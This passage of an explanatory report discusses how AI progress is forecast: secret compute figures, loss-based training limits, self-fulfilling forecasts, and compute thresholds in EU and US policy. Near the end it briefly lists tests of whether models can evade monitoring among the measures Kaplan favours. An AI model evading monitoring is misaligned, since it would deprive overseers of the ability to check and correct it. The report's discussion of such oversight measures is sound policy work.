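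Similar problems affect ordinary benchmark results. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that developers often report scores obtained with unusual prompts, and that outside evaluators often get substantially lower ones. A forecast based on developers' scores can therefore look too high when checked against an independent test.

Training compute is harder to correct for because outsiders have to estimate it. On 4 December 2026, McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (IT之家), most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A commenter in the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that "most" still allows the largest models to have used more.

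Researchers use compute estimates to work out how quickly methods are improving, so errors in those estimates affect forecasts. Suppose a company's models improve over two years by the equivalent of a 100-fold increase in effective compute. The table shows how the estimated contribution of better methods depends on the growth in physical compute.

| | Growth in compute over two years | Implied gain from methods over two years | Implied gain per year |
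|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' estimate | 25× | 4× | 2× |
| True figure | 4× | 25× | 5× |

If the company then stopped increasing its compute, outsiders would expect the next 100-fold gain to take about 6.6 years, but at the true rate it would take 2.9. This error arises if outsiders overestimate the compute of the newest models by the largest factor. Overestimating by the same factor every year would not cause it, because the growth rates would stay the same.

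Published estimates of algorithmic progress depend on estimates of training compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. It uses Epoch AI's compute figures, so any errors in them affect its result.

Companies keep compute figures secret mainly for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them has a downside, but said the issue had become too important for secrecy. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had similarly published the training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the advantage that publishing gave competitors.

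The new data showed a change that outsiders could not have seen in public figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The data cover only OpenAI's own code, so the change may be smaller for other text. But a forecaster who had seen these figures in spring 2026 would have had good reason to expect faster progress.

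Even without secrecy, outsiders would not have known what the new models could do. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports Pachocki's account that major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared once the loss fell below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began solving long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki says none of this was obvious in advance. He expects more new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Secrecy therefore explains part of outsiders' surprise at the pace of progress, but much less of their surprise at particular abilities.

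### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. The standard example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at a regular pace. Sarma and colleagues describe how the semiconductor industry used that pace as the baseline for shared plans. Moore later called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up that pace.

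Predictions of AI progress may have a similar effect, but its strength is hard to measure because investors also respond to results, such as leading AI companies' rapid revenue growth. The effect also depends on how much progress more money produces. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better methods and not just more compute, though companies also spend heavily on researching those methods.

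Forecasts can direct money towards AI safety as well as faster progress. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Cotra's 2020 report on Biological Anchors, was interested in funding safety work. Astral Codex Ten notes that Open Philanthropy called the report "informal", although it ran to 169 pages and was likely to affect millions of dollars in grants. If such grants make AI companies more cautious, a forecast that transformative AI will arrive soon could delay its arrival.

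Self-fulfilling forecasts also make scoring harder. If a chief executive predicts a breakthrough, raises money because of the prediction and then achieves it, the forecast was accurate, but it doesn't show that the executive can predict progress elsewhere. Warnings can be self-defeating. Pachocki has said there could be an avalanche of fundamental advances in the first stage of training "as soon as 2027", but companies that heed the warning may delay those advances.

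### Forecasts in company policies and law

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly rely on tests of existing models. A company adds protections once a model shows a specific dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Because protections take time to build, companies also need some idea of which capabilities are coming. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic therefore told staff to forecast informally whether further training and better ways of using a model would raise its test results before the next full round of tests.

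The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for more. It is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Developers who sign it define levels of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. This is close to a complete capability forecast. However, developers send it to the EU's AI Office and have to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce risks, so outsiders may never be able to score the forecast.

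Laws also use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight, which assumes that models trained with more compute are more capable. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that this assumption was reasonable when the EU drafted its AI Act, because the first stage of training then took 90% to 99% of the total compute. Developers have since made large gains through post-training and other methods that the rules often don't count.

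Regulators who set such a threshold need to know how many models it will cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. This forecast has a date, a range and a clear measure, but nobody can score it accurately unless developers disclose how much compute they used.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It had previously supported 10²⁶ as a starting point for a California law on frontier AI. McCandlish said the higher threshold could miss some very capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

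Pachocki's proposal would use loss instead. Developers would agree on limits and promise not to train past each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute, because developers are getting more out of the same compute. Loss is also one of the few quantities that a developer can predict accurately before a training run, so it could often tell in advance whether a planned model would cross the limit.

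Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after the first stage of training. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he warns that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes later. The table gives figures for OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, taken from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

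| Model | Loss after the first stage of training | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan therefore prefers to combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

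Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't measure that speed-up, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. Sarma and colleagues suggest that policymakers should reconsider plans that assume slow progress if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. The two measures may not match exactly, but if companies published such figures regularly, forecasters could estimate the probability of crossing a threshold like this by a given date.

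Crossing a threshold doesn't guarantee a response. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has already passed several milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy. Companies can also be unclear about whether they have crossed their own thresholds. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and Zvi quotes Cotra's view that the company seems to have crossed it already, judging by METR's report.

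Amodei's November 2026 plan for pacing AI development would in practice make forecasting a legal duty. He wants US law to require companies to assess a model's risks before training it, as well as before using it internally or releasing it. Companies can't test a model before training it, so the first assessment would have to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

The plan also includes independent assessors with the same access as employees. Outsiders now have to trust the companies. Anthropic said it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. An assessor inside the company could confirm such dates. They could also record the company's forecasts before training and compare them with the finished model's test results. Pachocki's account suggests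 that these forecasts would be more accurate about a model's general strength than about any particular dangerous ability.
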